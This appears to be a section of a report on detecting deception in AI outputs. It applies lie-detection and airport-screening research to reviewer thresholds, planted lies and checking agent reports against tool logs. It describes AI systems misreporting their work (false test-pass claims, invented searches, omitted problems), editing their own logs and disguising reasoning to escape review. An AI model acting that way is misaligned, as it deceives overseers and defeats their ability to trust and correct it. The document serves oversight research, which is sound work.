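The easiest remedy is to ask reviewers whether each output is honest. A reader in the truth-default state catches almost no lies, and the question could raise the share she catches (L) to about 47%, the average judge's rate. Requiring an answer each time probably works better than adding a sentence to the guidelines. In Clare and Levine's interviews, answering such a question made people think about honesty far more often, whereas Clare's instruction to look for lies had little effect.

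However, the average judge also mistakes 39% of honest messages for lies, so when deception is rare, nearly all the extra flags would be false alarms.

Warning reviewers to be more suspicious has the same drawback. Levine concludes that judges' losses on truths offset their gains on lies. Watching *Lie to Me*, a television drama about a scientist who reads nonverbal behaviour, may also have this effect. In *The impact of Lie to Me on viewers' actual ability to detect deception* (Levine, Serota and Shulman, 2010), 108 people watched an episode of the programme, a different drama or nothing. Those who watched *Lie to Me* were no better at telling lies from truths, but they wrongly doubted more honest people.

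The effect of a warning on AI judges can vary widely between models. The warning Barkett and colleagues used made Claude 3.7 Sonnet far more suspicious but barely changed GPT-4.1. An evaluator who rewords a judge's prompt therefore has to measure T and L again.

### When a lower threshold is worth its false alarms

Suppose a lower threshold changes a judge's truth accuracy from T₁ to T₂ and her lie accuracy from L₁ to L₂. If a missed lie does k times as much harm as a false alarm, the change is worthwhile when

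k > [(1 − b)/b] × [(T₁ − T₂)/(L₂ − L₁)].

The right-hand side is the number of extra false alarms for each extra lie caught. The table gives this number when 1% of outputs are deceptive, for someone with the average person's ability and for the much better judge of the previous section:

| Judge | T | L | Extra false alarms per extra lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, less trusting | 86% → 61% | 18% → 47% | 85 |
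| Average person, suspicious | 61% → 47% | 47% → 61% | 99 |
| Better judge, less cautious | 99.9% → 99% | 70% → 90% | 4 |
| Better judge, suspicious | 99% → 95% | 90% → 97.5% | 53 |

If missing a lie is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the better judge should accept a T of 99% but not 95%, and the average person should accept neither. When only 0.1% of outputs are deceptive, all four numbers are about ten times as high.

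By the same reasoning, a single output is worth flagging if the probability that it is deceptive exceeds 1/(1 + k). If k is 50, the threshold is about 2%. Most people would call an output just above that threshold honest, so reviewers need to know that a flag means only that the output should be checked, not that it is presumed deceptive.

An organisation could build k into reviewers' pay. Research on visual search offers some evidence that payoffs help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people looking for several targets did worse the rarer a target was, and that rewards reduced this effect. But a reviewer who reads 200 outputs a day, of which 0.1% are deceptive, would see about one lie a week. Her pay would depend almost entirely on her false alarms unless the organisation also tested her on known lies.

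False feedback has a similar effect to a payoff. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told people that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses. This made them more willing to report a target, and they found more of the rare ones. In a simulated mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses led people to report too much. An organisation that used this method would be deceiving its own reviewers, and the method would probably fail once they found out.

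Another option is to give reviewers a task that doesn't require a yes-or-no judgment. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment that asked people to pick the item most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. People then no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. But the extra misses returned when other researchers added a second question, which asked whether the chosen item was a target.

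For AI outputs, a reviewer could pick the most suspicious output in every 20, and someone else could check it against the system's records. That check would depend less on anyone's willingness to say "lie". This method would still not make up for a reviewer's poor ability to spot lies. If 1% of 10,000 outputs were deceptive, an average person's 500 picks would include about seven of the 100 lies, compared with five for random picks.

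### Choosing riskier outputs

Suppose a judge correctly labels 98% of honest outputs (T) and 80% of deceptive ones (L). If 0.1% of 10,000 outputs are deceptive, she catches eight lies and raises about 200 false alarms, so about 4% of her flags are right. If 5% are deceptive, she catches 400 lies and raises 190 false alarms, so about 68% of her flags are right, even though she is no better at judging.

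Deception is concentrated in some models and types of task, so an evaluator could use these to find the riskier outputs. She could also look for Levine's triggers for suspicion, such as a task in which the system does better if the user believes it succeeded.

A first AI judge could also select outputs that look suspicious, but the benefit may be smaller than calculated, because it would also select the honest outputs that look suspicious, which the second judge is most likely to get wrong. If her accuracy on honest outputs (T) fell from 98% to 90% on this selection, only 30% of her flags would be right. Selecting by task avoids some of this problem, because an honest coding report does not look dishonest just because coding reports are risky.

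### Estimating the ordinary rate from a risky sample

A sample of high-risk outputs overstates how common deception is in ordinary use. To correct for this, the evaluator estimates b separately in each risk group and weights each estimate by the group's share of all outputs.

Imagine a system that writes 98,000 chat answers and 2,000 coding reports in a week. A judge with an L of 80% reads 1,000 of each, chosen at random within each group, and investigators confirm 40 lies among the reports and none among the chat answers. Dividing 40 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 50 lies in the 1,000 reports, or 5%. The weighted estimate is

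b = 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.1%.

Without the weights, the evaluator would estimate 50 lies in 2,000 outputs, or 2.5%, which is 25 times as high.

The weighted estimate is also much less certain than it looks. No lies were confirmed in the sample of 1,000 chat answers, but by the rule of three, the deception rate could still be as high as 3/(1,000 × 0.8), or about 0.38%. At that rate, the 98,000 chat answers would contain about 370 lies, compared with an estimated 100 in all the coding reports. A single confirmed lie in the chat sample would have more than doubled the estimate of b.

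More generally, the evaluator can count each confirmed lie as 1 divided by the chance that its output would be sampled. A lie found in a group from which she checked one output in 98 counts as 98 lies. This works only if every output had some chance of being sampled. If she had reviewed no chat answers, she could not use weighting to estimate how many lies they contained.

The same gap appears if the selection depends on signs that some lies lack. A filter for false statements will miss misleading omissions, and the final estimate will leave them out however carefully people judge the selected outputs. Evaluators who mainly want to catch lies should spend most of their effort on risky outputs, but they also need to check a random sample of the rest to find out what the selection misses.

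### Bursts of frequent targets

An organisation can also raise the base rate by adding outputs it knows to be deceptive to the reviewer's work. The idea comes from visual search, where people miss more targets when targets are rare. Across 62 comparisons in 29 publications, Caruso and colleagues found that rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, but had no reliable effect on how well they told targets from non-targets. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller. Still, if people miss rare targets mainly because they are reluctant to report them, making targets more frequent might reduce the misses.

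*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues tested whether practice with frequent targets helps people find rare ones. Participants searched simulated X-ray images of 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback. Between these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback on each bag. Participants then missed no larger a share of the targets when they were rare than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell bags with a target from bags without one stayed about the same.

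Real screeners also seem to benefit from seeing more threats. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) gave screeners five sets of images. Threats were rare in the first three sets, common in the fourth and rare again in the last. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that the screeners found more threats in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the last. Chen and Howe note that discrimination also improved, both in this study and in one on cervical cancer screening.

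The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so Chen and Howe spread the extra targets throughout the task. Their observers looked for tumour-like shapes, which appeared in 4% of the ordinary images. Adding images that always contained a target raised the overall share to 44%. Chen and Howe compared this method with having two people read every image, which takes about as much work.

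In the more realistic of Chen and Howe's two experiments, observers found more targets with the added images but also raised more false alarms, and discrimination was about the same with both methods. The researchers had hoped to propose a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one. They started each experiment with only about 14 observers, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

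Becker and colleagues had better results with simpler material. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained one. Fifty extra trials with feedback increased the share of Ts the students found, whether the extra trials came in one burst or were spread out. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, which was too rare for the researchers to calculate d′, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from better discrimination.

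Their second experiment matters most to anyone who wants to plant lies. The 160 participants looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, people became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Planting only Os had the reverse effect. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because people looked first at items that resembled the target the researchers planted more often.

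A reviewer who often sees planted false statements might therefore get better at spotting false statements but miss as many omissions as before. Planted cases don't have to match the real ones exactly, though. Chen and Howe describe earlier experiments in which a common tool helped people find a different, rare tool, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of trials didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

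Planting lies, unlike choosing risky outputs, does not make flags on real outputs more reliable. Suppose it shifts the threshold of the judge with a T of 98% and an L of 80%, raising her L to about 90% and lowering her T to 95%. If 0.1% of real outputs are deceptive, she now catches nine lies in 10,000 outputs instead of eight, but raises about 500 false alarms instead of 200.

### False threats at airports

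Many airports already plant targets using threat image projection, in which X-ray machines add stored images of bombs, guns and knives to pictures of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was a projected one. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

The system gives each screener a measured hit rate, which corresponds to L. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reasonably reliable score, if the threats were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them. The scores also predicted which screeners would catch people carrying real prohibited items in covert tests.

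This is the best evidence that planted cases can measure how well someone detects real ones. The airport added threats to 2.9% of images. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about 3,400 AI outputs to see 100 planted lies.

Evidence that the projected threats also improve detection is weaker. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Performance data from the system are classified. A rate of 2.9% is also far below the rates in the laboratory experiments.

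Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. The scores count only hits, so a screener could improve her score by reporting nearly every bag. An organisation that paid reviewers for catching planted lies would have the same problem unless it also counted their false alarms on outputs it knew to be honest.

### Would planted lies resemble real ones?

Projected threats do not always look real. A bomb may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) report in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that about one image in six had such a flaw. They showed 600 projected threats to 83 screeners and found that odd angles made threats easier to detect, while impossible positions made no significant difference. The flaws had a small effect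 on scores at the airport. Without the odd angles, its screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

Planted lies could be much less realistic than the images in the airport's library, which includes actual weapons, and people know what a gun looks like. Evaluators have few confirmed examples of strategic deception by AI systems, and most of these are lies that some judge has already caught. A library built from them would overrepresent lies that are easy to catch and make L look too high.

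The alternative is to make a system lie, by instruction or by training. These lies may be cruder than spontaneous ones. One example from Cadenza Labs' contest is the claim that Somalia is a type of pasta. Reviewers could learn to recognise the style of the planted outputs and pay less attention to anything else. An organisation can test for this by asking people, or an AI model, to pick out the planted outputs from among ordinary ones, as OpenAI did when it tested whether a judge could tell its simulated coding tasks from real ones.

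Evaluators can improve the library by varying the kinds of lie in it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large collection of threats representative of the items screeners have to find. For AI outputs, that would mean planting omissions, exaggerated successes and false claims about tools, and calculating L for each. The organisation must also remove the planted lies before anyone acts on them, and exclude them from its estimate of b.

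Checking text for lies also differs from searching letters or luggage. A screener who sees a gun recognises it, but a reviewer may read a planted lie closely and still believe it. Feedback that explains the lie could teach her something, but meeting more lies without noticing them would not make her expect them.

Planted lies cannot make an AI judge more vigilant if it assesses each output in a separate conversation, because it has no memory of the previous ones. Planted lies are still useful for measuring the judge's L.

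### Content in context

Better evidence is the only one of these remedies that aims directly at discrimination, the ability to tell lies from truths. In the standard experiment, judges know almost nothing about the events a stranger describes. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw (2010) gave judges background on such events in ten studies. For example, a suspect's claim that he spent the evening at a restaurant is easier to judge for someone who knows the restaurant was closed.

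Judges given meaningful background information did significantly better than chance, according to *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), a summary by Reid, a firm that trains interrogators. In all but one of the studies, the researchers varied only the background information, so differences in the speakers' manner cannot explain the improvement. But these results show only what people can do with relevant facts once they have them, and a reviewer with a thousand pages of logs may never find the relevant one.

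Extra material can also distract people from good evidence. Charles Bond's judges already knew the speakers' incentives, but watching the speakers distracted them from that evidence. A reviewer of AI outputs might do better by reading the records before the system's own persuasive account of them.

Levine bases his conclusion that people mostly discover lies afterwards on *How people really detect lies*, a 2002 study he and Park published with three colleagues. Such research can only include lies that someone eventually discovered, so it shows how people detect lies but not what share of lies they detect.

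It also suggests keeping AI outputs and the related logs after review. If a customer finds months later that a claimed safety test never took place, the evaluator can look up who accepted the claim and what evidence was available. Reviewers would then learn about some of the false claims they missed.

### Checking claims against records

AI systems often leave better records than people do. A coding agent's tool calls and their results can be stored automatically, so an evaluator can compare what it reported with what happened. To establish deception, she needs evidence that a claim is false and evidence that the system had information to the contrary:

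| Claim | Evidence that it is false | Evidence that the system had contrary information |
|---|---|---|
| "All 42 tests passed." | Running the tests again | A log in which the system received two failures |
| "I searched the web for this." | A list of tool calls with no search | The same list, because the system made the calls |
| "The cited study found a 12% increase." | The study itself | A log in which the system opened the study and received a different figure |
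| "I found no other problems." | A second inspection of the files | A log in which the system found a problem and left it out |

Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs (0.1%) are deceptive. If an automatic comparison with the records catches only half of the deceptive outputs but wrongly flags just one honest output in 1,000, it finds five lies and raises about ten false alarms, so about a third of its flags are right. The judge that correctly accepts 98% of honest outputs (T) and catches 80% of deceptive ones (L) finds eight lies but raises about 200 false alarms.

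Honest mistakes can spoil this advantage. If 1% of honest outputs contain an error that the records contradict, the comparison will flag about 100 of them, and only 5% of the outputs it flags will be deceptive. Checks of sources and results are especially likely to find such errors. The evaluator then needs the last column of the table to separate the lies from the mistakes.

The records must also be beyond the system's control. If an agent can edit its own log, or if the reviewer reads the agent's summary instead of the log, the comparison only tests whether the agent's accounts agree with each other. Software outside the agent should record the tool calls, and someone should occasionally confirm that the record is complete. Storing and searching these records costs money, and full logs may contain users' private information.

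### Claims without a check

Some claims have no outside evidence to compare them with, such as a system's statement that it is 90% confident, that it recommended a supplier purely on quality, or that it did its best. The system's written reasoning might contradict the claim, but it may be able to disguise its reasoning too. Further questions may expose an inconsistency, but a system can also repeat the same falsehood, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in Apollo Research's test.

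Omissions are hard to catch even with complete records. An evaluator can check every sentence in a summary of 500 documents without noticing that the summary leaves out the most damaging document. To catch the omission, she would have to read the documents herself, which is the work she wanted the system to do. If she read only a random sample, she would probably miss that document.

Other claims can be checked only later. A forecast of next year's sales can't be compared with the result until next year, and even then a wrong forecast may have been honest. An evaluator who must decide sooner can judge only whether the answer is plausible. Levine expects careful thought to leave accuracy near chance when a message contains no useful evidence and the judge lacks context. In such cases, recording the claim as unchecked is safer than asking a reviewer whether it sounds honest.
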